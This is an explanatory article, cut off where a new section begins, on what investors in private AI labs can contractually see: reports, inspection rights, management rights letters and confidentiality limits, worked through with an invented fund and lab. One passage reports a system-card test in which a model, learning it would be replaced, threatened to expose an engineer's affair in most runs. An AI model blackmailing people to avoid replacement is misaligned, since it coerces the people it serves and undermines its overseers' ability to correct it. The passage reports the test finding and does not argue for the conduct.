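# Contractual information rights of investors in private AI labs

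## What investors in AI labs sign and which safety records are at issue

An information right is a legal claim to see a company's internal information, such as its accounts, its budget and, in some cases, its books and records. Investors in a private company (one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange) get most of these rights from contracts they sign with the company when they invest. Lawyers developed the standard contracts for venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies. These contracts mostly cover how much money the company has, how fast it spends that money, and how much of it each shareholder owns.

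AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have raised money in broadly the same way, though in far larger amounts. But much of what could ruin an investment in a lab, or harm people who never invested in it, does not appear in its financial accounts. A new model may have given testers real help with a cyberattack. The lab may have kept quiet about something that went wrong after release. Its safety staff may have argued against releasing the model and been overruled. Each of these usually leaves some written record inside the lab, and the question is whether an investor has any legal way to read it.

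### What happens in a financing round

A private company usually raises money in rounds. In each round, it agrees a price per share with a group of investors and sells them new shares. Founders and staff generally hold common stock, while the investors buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights. The most familiar of these is priority in payment: if the company is sold or closes down, investors typically get their money back before holders of common stock get anything. Preferred stock can usually convert into common stock, which is why lawyers often count the two together.

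Stockholders elect the board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and approves major decisions. Directors can read nearly anything in the company because they need it to do their job. Stockholders don't have that access, however much they invested. Much of what investors negotiate is meant to give them some of it.

Gunderson Dettmer's *Venture Financing Process* (2024), a law firm's primer for company lawyers, lists five main documents in a typical round, with side letters on top:

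- The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, sets the rights of each class of stock.
- The purchase agreement covers the sale itself, along with the company's factual assurances about its business.
- The investors' rights agreement gives investors, or only the larger ones, financial and other information, a chance to buy into later rounds and a say in certain company decisions.
- The voting agreement commits the stockholders to vote for an agreed make-up of the board.
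- The right of first refusal and co-sale agreement lets investors buy shares that a founder wants to sell, or sell some of their own alongside.
- A side letter is a separate deal between the company and one investor, or a few.

Most deals start from the free forms of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US venture industry's trade body. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page describes each form as a starting point that the parties should tailor. Parties do tailor them, so a term in a form is good evidence of what investors commonly get but weaker evidence of what any particular lab agreed to.

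The charter is public. According to Gesmer's *NVCA Forms*, a guide from another law firm, it is the only core document that the company files with a government agency. The charter also sets the ranking of the two kinds of stock. Under NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the votes, dividends and sale proceeds of the common stock are all subject to the rights of the preferred. The other documents are private contracts, and outsiders know only some of the terms at particular labs.

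An investor gets its best overview of the company just before it pays. In the purchase agreement, the company gives assurances on matters such as legal compliance, important contracts, employees and regulation, and attaches a schedule of exceptions. A senior executive then certifies at closing that the assurances are true. An investor could also ask for an assurance about safety incidents, but it would describe the company as of the day of closing and would not cover a test that staff ran the following year.

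For anything later, the investor has to rely on the investors' rights agreement. According to a December 2025 guide to the form by the law firm Nixon Peabody, the company, the new investors, the other preferred stockholders and the founders typically all sign it. The strongest information rights go to a "Major Investor", and NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) leaves the number of shares required to qualify blank for the parties to fill in. The form also has optional wording for foreign investors, because access to a company's non-public technical information can bring an investment under US national security review.

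The voting agreement affects investors' access to information because it determines who sits on the board. Under the sample terms in NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025), the preferred stockholders elect one director, whom a named investor chooses for as long as it keeps an agreed holding. The other investors get no director of their own under those terms, but they may get some rights through a side letter. Gunderson Dettmer lists board observer seats and duties to give notice of certain events as typical contents, and warns that the company may have to disclose a side letter to its other investors, now or in a later round. Most funds insist on one common side letter, the management rights letter, which exists mainly because venture funds with pension money need it to avoid being subject to pension regulation.

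### What a company owes its investors without a contract

American law places the main duty to publish information on companies that sell shares to the public. Such a company must first register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and issue a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. Once the shares trade, it must publish annual and quarterly reports and prompt notices of major events. Anyone can read these documents, whether or not they own shares.

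A private round avoids most of this. The company relies on an exemption and, as Gunderson Dettmer explain, files a notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale, giving the size of the offering and the names of certain executives and directors. The exemption is based on the idea that large investors can look after themselves. If they want quarterly accounts, they can refuse to invest until the company promises to provide them. Fraud law still forbids the company to lie to investors to make the sale, but it creates no general duty to keep them informed afterwards. State company law adds some limited rights, chiefly through Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which lets stockholders demand certain books and records.

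A stock market listing does not guarantee that investors will see a lab's safety records. Securities rules require companies to disclose accounts, material risks and major events, but not model tests as such. A listed lab can describe a risk in general terms without publishing the file that made its staff worry.

Some labs are public benefit corporations, a legal form that affects directors' duties far more than investors' access to information. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, a public purpose stated in the charter, and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as one, with the mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. At least every two years, a Delaware public benefit corporation must send its stockholders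 a statement on how it has promoted its purpose and the interests of those it affects. However, the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, so a lab could comply with a few pages of prose and no test data. Stockholders may sue if the directors neglect the balancing, but in a private company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares.

### Which labs are still private

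According to Nixon Peabody, the rights in an investors' rights agreement typically end when the company goes public, sells itself or winds up. Two of the best-known AI labs went public in 2026. xAI did so through its owner, the rocket company SpaceX, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. Popa (2026), in *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*, called it at the time the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) ever, and Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, reported that it raised about $75 billion. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on 19 November, having priced 980 million shares at $83 each the day before, for a total of about $81 billion.

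OpenAI is still private in December 2026, and so are some younger labs. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The date has since narrowed to the first half of that year.

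Meanwhile, OpenAI is selling shares privately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the round at no more than $20 billion, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September the company had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It had raised about $11 billion by the start of December, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). So safety may not be the whole explanation for the delay. Either way, for some months yet, what an investor can see at OpenAI will depend largely on what it signed. A company short of buyers is poorly placed to refuse every unusual request, at least from investors who have not yet paid.

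### The three safety records

Staff at AI labs write many documents related to safety. Three kinds matter here because they differ in who writes them and in how easily a lawyer could describe them in a contract. Labs organise this work in different ways, so the descriptions below cover only the general pattern.

Test results are the lab's full internal results from testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Evaluation staff, sometimes with outside testers, produce them by giving the model tasks such as finding a flaw in software, answering a question about a pathogen, or running an invented office unsupervised. The lab keeps the results in databases and internal write-ups, which include transcripts of what the model did, scores for versions that were never released, and testers' notes on runs that broke or that they could not interpret. Some of this material is itself hazardous,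 such as a working answer about a pathogen, so a lab may have a safety reason for not emailing it to an investor.

Labs give the public summaries of their safety records, in system cards and risk reports. A system card describes a new model's safeguards and gives selected test results, while a risk report assesses more broadly the dangers of a lab's models and how well the lab controls them. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is a fairly frank example. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs of one version of the test. In the card, Anthropic also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model, and said it had since fixed a fault in that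 version.

The card discloses more than many investors would have thought to ask for, but Anthropic chose what to include. Readers have the 84% figure but not the full set of transcripts behind it, and they cannot tell which other tests staff ran but left out. Anthropic also released the card with the model, so no one outside could read the advice against release until the model was already out.

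The incident log is the lab's internal record of safety and security failures, including those it never made public. An entry might concern a break-in, a safeguard that temporarily stopped working, or a model that did something on the lab's own computers that nobody had asked it to do. On-call engineers, security staff and the staff who handle misuse write the entries, usually in the same ticketing software they use for ordinary faults. After a serious failure, someone adds a longer account of the causes. Instead of a single log, a lab may have several lists kept by different teams, which makes it harder for an investor to specify the document it wants. A published report may describe one incident at length, but it will rarely give the number of entries in the log or show whether the same thing had happened before.

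A written objection is a memo or message in which staff object on safety grounds to a decision such as a model release. It has no fixed author or location. A safety lead might send a formal memo to the chief executive, while a researcher might object in a chat channel or in a comment on the launch plan. System cards and risk reports have no regular place for these objections, and the public usually hears of internal disagreement only when someone leaves. Garfinkle describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public message that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. A resignation statement like this gives the author's general view, but it doesn't provide investors with the memo about a particular model or the reply to it.

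### The example fund and the example lab

An invented case makes the legal routes easier to compare. The example lab is a Delaware public benefit corporation with 1 billion shares, 500 million of them preferred. At $50 a share, the lab is worth $50 billion. The example fund is American and paid $500 million for 10 million preferred shares.

The fund therefore owns 1% of all the shares and 2% of the preferred stock. It casts 2% of the votes when the preferred stockholders vote as a class. Its right to sue the directors for neglecting the lab's public purpose depends on its share of all the stock, and 1% is too little, so holders of another 10 million shares would have to join the suit. At the valuation OpenAI is now seeking, the fund's half a billion dollars would buy about 0.04% of the company.

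The events run over a few weeks, and the fund already holds its shares when they begin:

| Date | What happens at the example lab | Record |
|---|---|---|
| February | Safety staff finish testing a new model | Test results |
| 20 February | A safety lead objects in writing to the planned release | Written objection |
| 1 March | The lab releases the model | |
| 10 April | A safety incident occurs, and staff record it | Incident log |

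The release comes little more than a week after the objection. If the fund received the objection and the test results within that week, it could still call a director and argue for a delay. If it received them in late April, they would help it decide whether to invest more or whether it had grounds to sue, but customers would already have had the model for well over a month. Each route therefore has to be judged on when the fund would receive the papers, as well as whether it would receive them.

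## Qualifying for reports and reading the accounts and the budget

An investor can most easily get the documents the company has already promised to send. Under the investors' rights agreement, a company sends its larger investors accounts, share counts and a yearly budget by fixed deadlines. The example fund would not have to give a reason or go through a director to get these documents, but it would have to qualify for them, and $500 million does not guarantee that.

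### Who is a Major Investor

Only Major Investors receive the reports in section 3.1 of NVCA's form. An investor qualifies if it holds at least a stated number of shares, alone or together with its affiliates. Affiliates include other funds under the same management company, so a firm that has spread its stake over three funds can combine their holdings. The form counts preferred shares as the common shares they would convert into, and the threshold adjusts if the company splits its stock.

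A drafting note in the form advises setting the threshold high enough to spare the company burdensome disclosure, but low enough to include investors who need the information. *Founder Cheatsheet* (Mancero, 2022) puts the usual threshold at $1 million to $2 million of shares in a seed round, an early funding round, and adds that it increases as the company raises more money.

The figures are far larger at the example lab. If the threshold is 5 million shares, worth $250 million at $50 each, the fund qualifies with its 10 million shares and would still qualify after selling half of them. If the threshold is 20 million shares, worth $1 billion, the fund gets none of the reports unless it has an affiliate with another 10 million shares or makes a special deal with the lab. The lab has reason to prefer the higher threshold, because a budget is easier to keep secret among fewer investors. With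 500 million preferred shares in existence, at most 25 holders could meet the higher threshold, compared with 100 at the lower one.

An investor that qualifies can later lose that status. Each new round usually brings a new version of the agreement, and under the form's recitals, existing investors with enough shares between them can replace the old version. Sparks warns founders in *Information Rights* that the threshold in a later round may exceed an earlier investor's holding, and expects that founders will have to keep sending reports to investors who already get them. But that depends on bargaining power. With 2% of the preferred stock, the example fund could not by itself stop the lab from raising the threshold from 5 million shares to 20 million. It would do better to get a promise at the start that it keeps its status as long as it keeps, say, half its shares.

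Grantmyre and Unruch (2026), in *Deal Points Report*, a study of Canadian financings by the law firm Osler, found that new investors increasingly wanted this kind of protection through a separate vote for their own series of shares, including on changes to shareholder agreements. They link this partly to rising valuations, particularly in AI, which have made the interests of old and new investors diverge.

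If the fund sells its shares, its information rights do not automatically go with them. Unless the buyer is an affiliate or family member, it gets these rights only if it holds enough shares after the sale. The buyer must also agree in writing to the same obligations. If the fund sold its 10 million shares in twenty small lots, probably none of the buyers would get reports.

### Rivals and foreign investors

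An investor with a large holding may still not qualify for reports if it is a "Competitor". NVCA's form defines this as anyone engaged, directly or indirectly, in the company's line of business, as the parties describe it. The definition excludes financial investment firms and pooled investment vehicles that, together with their affiliates, hold less than 20% of any competing company and have no right to choose a director at one.

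Suppose the example fund also owns 12% of a second AI lab. The exception protects the fund as long as it has no right to a board seat there. If the fund owned only 3% of the second lab but could choose a director, it would lose the exception, and the example lab could argue that the fund was a Competitor. A cloud computing company that trains its own models could not use the exception, because it is not a financial firm.

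The exclusion from section 3.1 is optional wording, and large investors are often exempt even when it is included. According to a note in the form, most large venture funds expect the definition to exempt them. Mancero also reports that the lead investor, which negotiates the round's terms, usually secures an exemption for itself. Elsewhere the form lets professional investors, who review many companies' plans, back competing companies if they keep each company's information confidential. An AI lab may not accept this, and the issue has already come up at OpenAI.

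Foreign investors face a different limit. An optional clause in NVCA's form forbids the company to give them "material non-public technical information", a term from the law on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign stakes for national security risks. The drafters do not intend the clause to block ordinary financial reports. But since it is often unclear what counts as technical information, they suggest that some companies may prefer to give a foreign investor only financial information.

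That would make a large difference for safety records. A transcript of a model finding a flaw in widely used software and a detailed account of a break-in are both plausibly technical information. A foreign investor could therefore receive every set of accounts on time but have no chance of seeing the test results.

The example fund is American, but it may still count as a foreign person, because the form's definition includes an investor through which a foreigner would gain rights that can trigger a review, such as access to technical information. If a foreign government's investment fund had money in the example fund, passing test results on to that investor could cause trouble for both the example fund and the lab. One optional clause requires investors to warn the company before they let an affiliated foreigner gain such rights. The drafters also offer broader wording that would let the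 company withhold information it otherwise owes under the reporting and inspection clauses, if it reasonably decides that the CFIUS rules make this necessary or advisable.

### Investors who may get nothing

People can also invest in a lab through a pooled vehicle, a company or partnership that collects their money and buys shares in its own name. The vehicle is then the investor, and the people behind it have no claim on the lab, because NVCA's form gives rights only to the parties and those who take over from them. The form allows the vehicle to share confidential information with its partners or members if it tells them to keep the information confidential, but doesn't require it to share anything.

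If 400 people together put $100 million into such a vehicle, it could buy 2 million shares in the example lab, too few even for the lower threshold. With $500 million it would qualify. The vehicle's manager would then receive the reports, and the members would get whatever their contract with the manager promised. Someone thinking of buying into a lab this way should read that contract first, since the lab's agreement gives them no right to the reports.

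Holders of convertible notes have a similar problem. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, typically in a later financing round. Until it does, the holder is a lender, and the note doesn't count towards the basic threshold, which includes only common stock that comes from preferred shares. Optional wording extends the count to other convertible securities, but only if the holder is already an investor under the agreement. Someone who holds only notes gets only the information the notes provide for. This can affect large sums. In Osler's 2025 sample, Grantmyre and Unruch found that notes brought in 68.3% of the money companies raised on convertible securities, and that notes were more common in later-stage deals.

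Investors who sign the agreement but fall below the threshold can request only a statement of the company's share counts. They can ask for it up to once a quarter, and the company has 15 days to send it. With the threshold at 20 million shares, the example fund would fall below it, but could use the statement to confirm that it owned 1% of the lab.

### What the company has to send

A Major Investor that clears these hurdles receives the following under section 3.1 of NVCA's form:

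- Annual accounts, within 180 days of the end of the financial year. They consist of a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes), statements of income and cash flow, and a statement of stockholders' equity. The parties can choose to require an audit. They can also require a comparison with the previous year and with the budget, including an explanation of any material differences.
- Quarterly accounts, within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Nobody has to audit them, and they may leave out some of the notes, the explanatory text that accounting rules require in a full set of accounts.
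- Share counts, also within 45 days of each quarter's end. They cover each class of stock, convertible securities and staff stock options, in enough detail for investors to calculate their percentages.
- Monthly accounts, within 30 days of the end of each month. This item is optional.
- The approved annual budget, as soon as practicable.

The accounts must cover any subsidiaries that the company consolidates with its own results. Deadlines vary in practice. Mancero gives 90 to 120 days for annual accounts, and *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, a MoFo ScaleUp guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives 90 to 180.

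The company may also pause the reports when it prepares to sell shares to the public. Under NVCA's form, the pause can begin 30 to 60 days before the company expects to file its registration statement, if the company reasonably concludes that securities rules require the pause. The company must resume reporting if it stops pursuing the registration, and its duty to report ends permanently just before an initial public offering. An investor in a lab that is about to list could therefore have neither private reports nor a public prospectus for some time.

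### Who approves the budget

It is easy to assume that investors approve a startup's budget. In the model, the board approves it and Major Investors receive a copy.

Management drafts a month-by-month budget and business plan for the coming year, with projected balance sheets, income and cash flow. The directors may revise the draft before approving it, and only the approved version goes to Major Investors. Section 3.1 doesn't give these investors a vote on the budget or oblige the company to change it if they object. According to Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024), sending the budget to investors used to be an optional term and has become a standard one.

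In many deals, the lead investor requires that the director it chose be among those who approve the budget, according to MoFo ScaleUp. Morrison Foerster's *Looking Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025), a comparison of deal terms in nine markets, treats this requirement as optional in the American model. It also notes that the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) removed several similar director approvals from its forms in October 2024. In Israel, by contrast, investors can fairly often negotiate such an approval.

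An investor can read the budget clause to see who must approve the budget. If the clause requires approval only by "the Board of Directors", as section 3.1 currently does, an ordinary majority of the board is normally enough. If it also requires approval by a named investor's director, that director can veto the budget. Even then, the other Major Investors only receive the approved budget, and the example fund, with 2% of the preferred stock, is unlikely to have chosen that director.

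### How common the rights are

The NVCA forms have become ubiquitous in American venture deals only in the last five years, according to Foley's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*. The best recent figures on information rights come from Canada. Grantmyre and Unruch examined 140 sales of preferred shares in 2025, of which 96.8% used forms based on the NVCA model or its Canadian counterpart. In 94.7% of the financings, only some preferred stockholders received information and inspection rights, and in the remaining 5.3%, all of them did.

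These were clients of one law firm, and they raised about $4.5 billion in total, or $32 million each on average. Only 10% of the deals were at Series D (usually the fifth main round, counting the seed round) or later, and the figures on information rights are not broken down by stage. The figures are good evidence that a threshold is normal, but not much help in estimating where a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would set it.

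For the United States, the contract analysis company Aumni has related data on about 100,000 venture transactions up to 2020. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital and the Art of the Deal*, by the lawyer Dror Futter, reports that only 9.3% to 17.9% of rounds, depending on the stage, gave every investor the right to buy into later rounds. Companies commonly restrict that right to Major Investors too, so the pattern fits the Canadian one, although it does not measure information rights directly.

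Reports tend to improve in later rounds, but qualifying for them tends to get harder. Young companies often leave out monthly accounts and audits to save money and time. Mancero writes that from Series B onwards, lead investors commonly want an officer to certify the accounts and will probably want a nationally recognised firm to audit them.

Investors now compete hardest for shares in AI companies, and this competition has weakened some of their other rights. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes founders who obtain control of the board, extra votes per share and limits on what investors can veto. Goodwin sees this only in a narrow slice of the market and does not list information rights among the terms under pressure. On this evidence, an investor in a popular lab probably has more reason to fear that the lab will set the threshold for receiving reports too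 high than that it will strip the reports of content.

### What would reach the example fund

Suppose the threshold is 5 million shares, the lab's financial year is the calendar year, and the lab has agreed to the optional monthly accounts. The fund would then receive these reports around the time of the release:

| Latest date | Report | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the board approves it, around the new year | Annual budget and business plan | Planned spending on staff and computing, and perhaps the planned release |
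| 14 February | Accounts for the last quarter of the previous year | Spending before the year of the release |
| 2 March | January accounts | Spending in January, perhaps including some testing |
| 30 March | February accounts | Spending in the month when testing ended |
| 15 May | First-quarter accounts and share counts | Spending on the release and the first month's sales |
| 30 May | April accounts | Refunds or emergency spending after the incident |
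| 14 August | Second-quarter accounts and share counts | The same costs, within the quarter's totals |
| 29 June of the next year | Annual accounts | The year's totals, lawsuits and, if agreed, a comparison with the budget |

No fixed deadline falls between the objection on 20 February and the release on 1 March. If the lab uses all the time it has, the January accounts arrive the day after the release. The first-quarter accounts arrive almost eleven weeks after the release and end at 31 March, so they don't cover the incident on 10 April. By the time the annual accounts are due, the model has been out for almost sixteen months and the lab may well have replaced it.

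The budget is the only one of these reports that covers the months ahead. According to a drafting note in NVCA's form, boards often see the budget after the year has begun, but even if the board approved it in late January, the fund could have it before the testing ended. If the business plan mentioned a release in March, the fund would know when to start asking questions.

### Looking for safety in the accounts

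Section 3.1 does not require the lab to list safety spending separately. A lab could include its spending on safety staff and on computing power for tests in one large figure for research. Some labs might give more detail, particularly in the budget, and an investor could ask for that detail before signing.

Suppose the example lab budgets $60 million for safety staff and spends $45 million. If the fund has negotiated a comparison with the budget, the lab must explain the gap in its annual accounts, provided it is material. The lab may write that hiring was slower than planned, which could mean that researchers resigned in protest or that the lab had trouble recruiting. It may also have moved thirty people to another department where they do the same work. Computing costs are just as hard to interpret. If the lab spends less than planned on testing, it may have cut the tests short or paid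 less for its chips.

The budget is better evidence than the accounts of what the lab's leaders intend. If planned safety spending falls by a third while the rest of the research budget doubles, the board has made a choice that the fund can ask about near the start of the year. But the budget covers the whole year, and its figures would not show whether the model released in March was dangerous.

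Lawsuits show up more clearly in the accounts, though often late. Under American accounting rules, a company must record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company generally describes the case in the notes. The quarterly accounts may leave notes out, so the fund might first read about a lawsuit over the April incident in the annual accounts, more than a year later. The lab might also combine several cases in one figure, so a $30 million provision for legal claims could be mostly for copyright cases.

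An incident can affect the accounts in other ways, for example if the lab refunds customers or hires outside security experts. At a lab with billions in revenue, even a few million dollars of refunds would be hard to notice. If engineers catch a fault before any customer does, the only expense may be their time. The incident log would still have an entry for it, and several such entries might worry an investor more than a single expensive accident would.

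Test results and written objections are even harder to detect in the accounts. The tests cost about the same whether the model passes or fails, and neither writing a memo nor overruling its author costs anything. The lab could send complete and accurate accounts by every deadline without mentioning any of the three records, and the fund could not call the reports incomplete.

Some investors also negotiate for updates on important lawsuits, regulatory matters and other major events, and for a catch-all right to further information about the business on reasonable request, according to Mancero. A serious incident might count as a major event. Under the catch-all, the fund could ask for the test results in February, although the company may refuse to hand over trade secrets or anything that would endanger the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice.

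Section 3.1 of the current NVCA form contains neither of these extras. An optional clause elsewhere in the form requires the company to notify investors promptly of enforcement action over bribery. Another optional clause requires a cybersecurity risk assessment, but the company doesn't have to show it to investors. A Major Investor on the standard terms who wants to see safety records can't rely on the reports and has to ask for them under the inspection clause.

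## Asking for an inspection and keeping the right to ask

The inspection clause, section 3.2 of NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement*, lets a Major Investor choose what to ask about, whereas the company decides what goes into the regular reports beyond a fixed minimum. The clause grants three rights and then lists what the company may withhold. According to Mancero, companies and lead investors rarely negotiate it. Investors in an AI lab probably should negotiate it, because the standard wording gives the lab grounds to refuse most requests for safety records.

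### What a Major Investor may ask for

A Major Investor may visit the company's properties, examine its "books of account and records", and discuss its affairs, finances and accounts with its officers. The investor pays its own costs and must request reasonable times during business hours.

A visit is less useful at an AI lab than at a factory, where an investor might notice idle machines. The lab keeps its safety records on computers, and if it rents its data centres from a cloud company, they are arguably not its properties. But a visit does let the fund read papers that the lab won't email.

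The form does not define "records". A lab could argue that the word means financial records, such as ledgers and invoices, because it comes straight after "books of account". The fund would reply that "books of account" already covers those. Courts have disagreed about the very similar phrase "books and records of account" in state company laws. *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies, Inc* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court opinion reproduced on Justia, discusses these cases in a footnote. An Oregon court in 1975 included contracts and correspondence, while a Missouri court in 1962 excluded confidential messages between offices. Under the Missouri reading, a safety lead's memo to the chief executive would probably not count as a record.

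The clause mentions examining records but not copying them, while the Section 220 right that investors would waive by signing the same form includes copying. The fund should therefore send someone who can understand test results on the spot.

The fund's right to talk covers officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief. The head of safety may be an officer, but a researcher who wrote an objection almost certainly isn't, so the fund has no right to interview that person.

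The request must also relate to monitoring the investment or making decisions about it. This requirement is easy to meet, since a dangerous model could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. The fund doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. But if it writes that it wants the test results in order to protect the public, it gives the lab an unnecessary reason to refuse.

Unlike the reports, inspection has no deadline. Optional wording lets the company refuse inspection to an investor that the board has reasonably determined to be a Competitor. If the example fund owned part of a rival lab, any dispute would be about whether the board's determination was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

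### What the company may refuse

The company does not have to create new information or materials. It may also withhold information it believes, "reasonably and in good faith", to be confidential or a trade secret, and anything whose disclosure would harm its attorney-client privilege.

"Confidential" is the widest of these terms, and the form does not define it. A trade secret has to be valuable because competitors don't know it, but a private company can plausibly call almost any internal document confidential. The company must honestly believe the document is confidential and have sensible grounds for that belief. Most labs could meet both conditions for unpublished test results, an incident log or a staff memo.

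The fund could argue that such a broad reading leaves the clause with almost no effect, because a private company's ledgers are confidential too. Courts generally try to avoid that result. Investors also promise elsewhere in the form to protect the confidential information they obtain, which suggests that the drafters expected them to obtain some. The lab would answer that this promise would still apply to the accounts and budget it has to send, and to anything it chooses to share. The lab probably has the better argument on detailed test results, but it would have more trouble justifying a refusal to say whether it keeps an incident log.

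Mancero describes a version of the clause, much better for investors, that lets the company withhold confidential information unless a non-disclosure agreement covers it. Since investors already promise confidentiality in the same contract, they could usually overcome that exception. The October 2025 form lacks this wording, so an investor needs to check which version it signed.

The refusals are also harder to get around together. An investor who is denied a sensitive file could compromise by accepting a summary without the dangerous details, but the lab doesn't have to write one if none exists.

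### Three requests to the example lab

Suppose the business plan mentioned a release in March. On 16 February, the fund writes:

> To help us decide whether to invest in your next round, we ask to examine the existing results of your safety tests on the model planned for March. We can come to your offices on 23 February and would like an hour with the chief technology officer.

The lab would probably reply that the results are confidential, that its testing methods are trade secrets, and that some transcripts contain working instructions for an attack. These reasons are plausible, so the fund would do better to narrow its request than to dispute them. It could ask for only the scores and the testers' conclusions, and offer to have one outside specialist read them at the lab without taking copies. If the lab plans to publish some of the scores on 1 March, it will struggle to explain why an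 investor bound by confidentiality can't see those a week earlier. The fund might then see the system card early, but it probably wouldn't see the transcripts or the results for unreleased versions.

The fund doesn't know about the objection of 20 February, but it can still ask whether there is one. On 23 February it writes:

> We ask to examine any memo, email or message since 1 January in which a staff member objected to the March release on safety grounds, and any written reply.

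The lab might answer that staff messages are not "records", that staff would stop writing frankly if investors could read them, and that privilege applies because one of its lawyers received a copy. The fund could point to the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 opinion, which treated emails as books and records, but it concerned Section 220, which Delaware has since narrowed. The privilege argument is weaker, because privilege generally protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, and copying a lawyer into a safety memo doesn't make it a request for legal advice or the advice itself.

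The fund's best reply is probably to use its right to talk to officers and ask the chief technology officer whether anyone has objected in writing and how the lab responded. The officer may decline to answer, since the exceptions cover information as well as documents, but the fund would learn of the refusal before the release. If the officer falsely said that no one had objected, and the fund relied on that answer to buy more shares, the lab could face a fraud claim.

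On 20 April, ten days after the incident, the fund sends a third letter:

> We ask to examine all entries since 1 January in the systems where you record safety and security failures. You may remove customers' names and the details of any fault you have not yet fixed.

The lab might say that three teams keep separate lists and that combining them would create new material. It might add that lawyers ran the inquiry into the April incident, so the report is privileged. The fund should then ask for each list as it stands, or for any summary that the lab's executives already receive. An engineer's ticket from the night of the incident is unlikely to be privileged, even if the lawyers' later report is. A count of serious incidents would be the least sensitive answer, but the lab may refuse to produce one if nobody there has already counted them.

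### The management rights letter

The management rights letter, which funds use to avoid pension regulation, also includes an inspection right. According to the notes to NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020), if a pension plan covered by the Employee Retirement Income Security Act invests in a venture fund, the law treats everything the fund owns as the plan's assets unless an exemption applies. The fund's managers would then owe the same strict duties as pension plan managers, and the law would forbid them certain transactions.

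A fund can avoid this by qualifying as a "venture capital operating company". At least half of its assets must be in venture investments, and an investment counts only if the fund has a direct contractual right to substantially participate in or influence the company's management. The letter provides this right, and the fund must use such a right at one or more of its companies every year.

If the fund has no director on the board, the letter entitles it to advise management on "significant business issues", including the yearly operating plan, and to meet management regularly. The letter also gives the fund copies of board papers, subject to exceptions like those for an observer. A separate paragraph lets the fund examine books and records and request information about the general state of the company's finances and operations. All these terms are optional. A foreign fund may have to give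 up some of them to avoid a national security review, and giving them up makes it less certain that the fund qualifies for the pension exemption.

The release of a major new model is surely a significant business issue for an AI lab, so the example fund could use a February meeting to ask about the tests and argue for a delay. But the right to consult only entitles the fund to a conversation, and management could listen and release the model anyway. The right also doesn't entitle the fund to the documents behind management's answers.

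The exception in the letter's inspection paragraph is narrower than the one in section 3.2, because it covers "highly confidential proprietary information" and ordinary confidentiality is not enough. A lab could still put test transcripts and unfixed security faults in that category, but it would have a harder time including a list of incident dates or a short memo arguing that the tests had been rushed. The fund should cite both contracts in its requests, since a refusal that is valid under one may fail under the other.

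The letter may also last longer than the inspection clause. It has no minimum shareholding, so the fund keeps its rights as long as it or its affiliates own any shares. Other investors can vote to change the inspection clause, but normally not the letter, because only the fund and the company sign it.

### What the fund may do with what it learns

Section 3.5 of the investors' rights agreement requires the fund to keep the company's confidential information secret and to use it only to monitor or make decisions about its investment. The management rights letter applies the same rules to anything the fund learns under it.

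Within those limits, the fund may show information to lawyers, accountants, consultants and other professionals as far as reasonably necessary, so it could hire a specialist to interpret test results. It may also share information with its own partners and with a possible buyer of its shares in the lab who agrees to the same restrictions. Being able to inform the buyer matters if the fund has read something alarming and wants to sell, because hiding a serious problem could be securities fraud.

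The fund could not publish the test results or give them to a journalist, however dangerous the model seemed. It could discuss them only if they became public some other way, or if it had learned or worked out the same facts independently.

The fund could not freely go to a regulator either. The clause allows disclosure that a law, regulation, court order or subpoena requires, which does not cover a voluntary warning. Even when disclosure is required, the fund must promptly notify the company and try to limit what it discloses. Hinting that an agency should ask the lab for a particular file might also count as a forbidden use. However, a federal rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Someone at the fund could therefore report that the lab had lied to investors about its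 tests. The rule would probably not help if the lab had told no lies but was about to release a dangerous model.

A company that suspects an investor of breaching confidentiality can sue. In 2016, the data-analysis company Palantir sued Marc Abramowitz, an early investor, along with his investment company, KT4 Partners, and a charitable trust he controlled. It accused Abramowitz of misusing its confidential information. Fortune (2016) reported that Palantir asked the court to forbid him to use the information, order him to destroy related documents and emails, and award damages.

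### How an investor can lose the right

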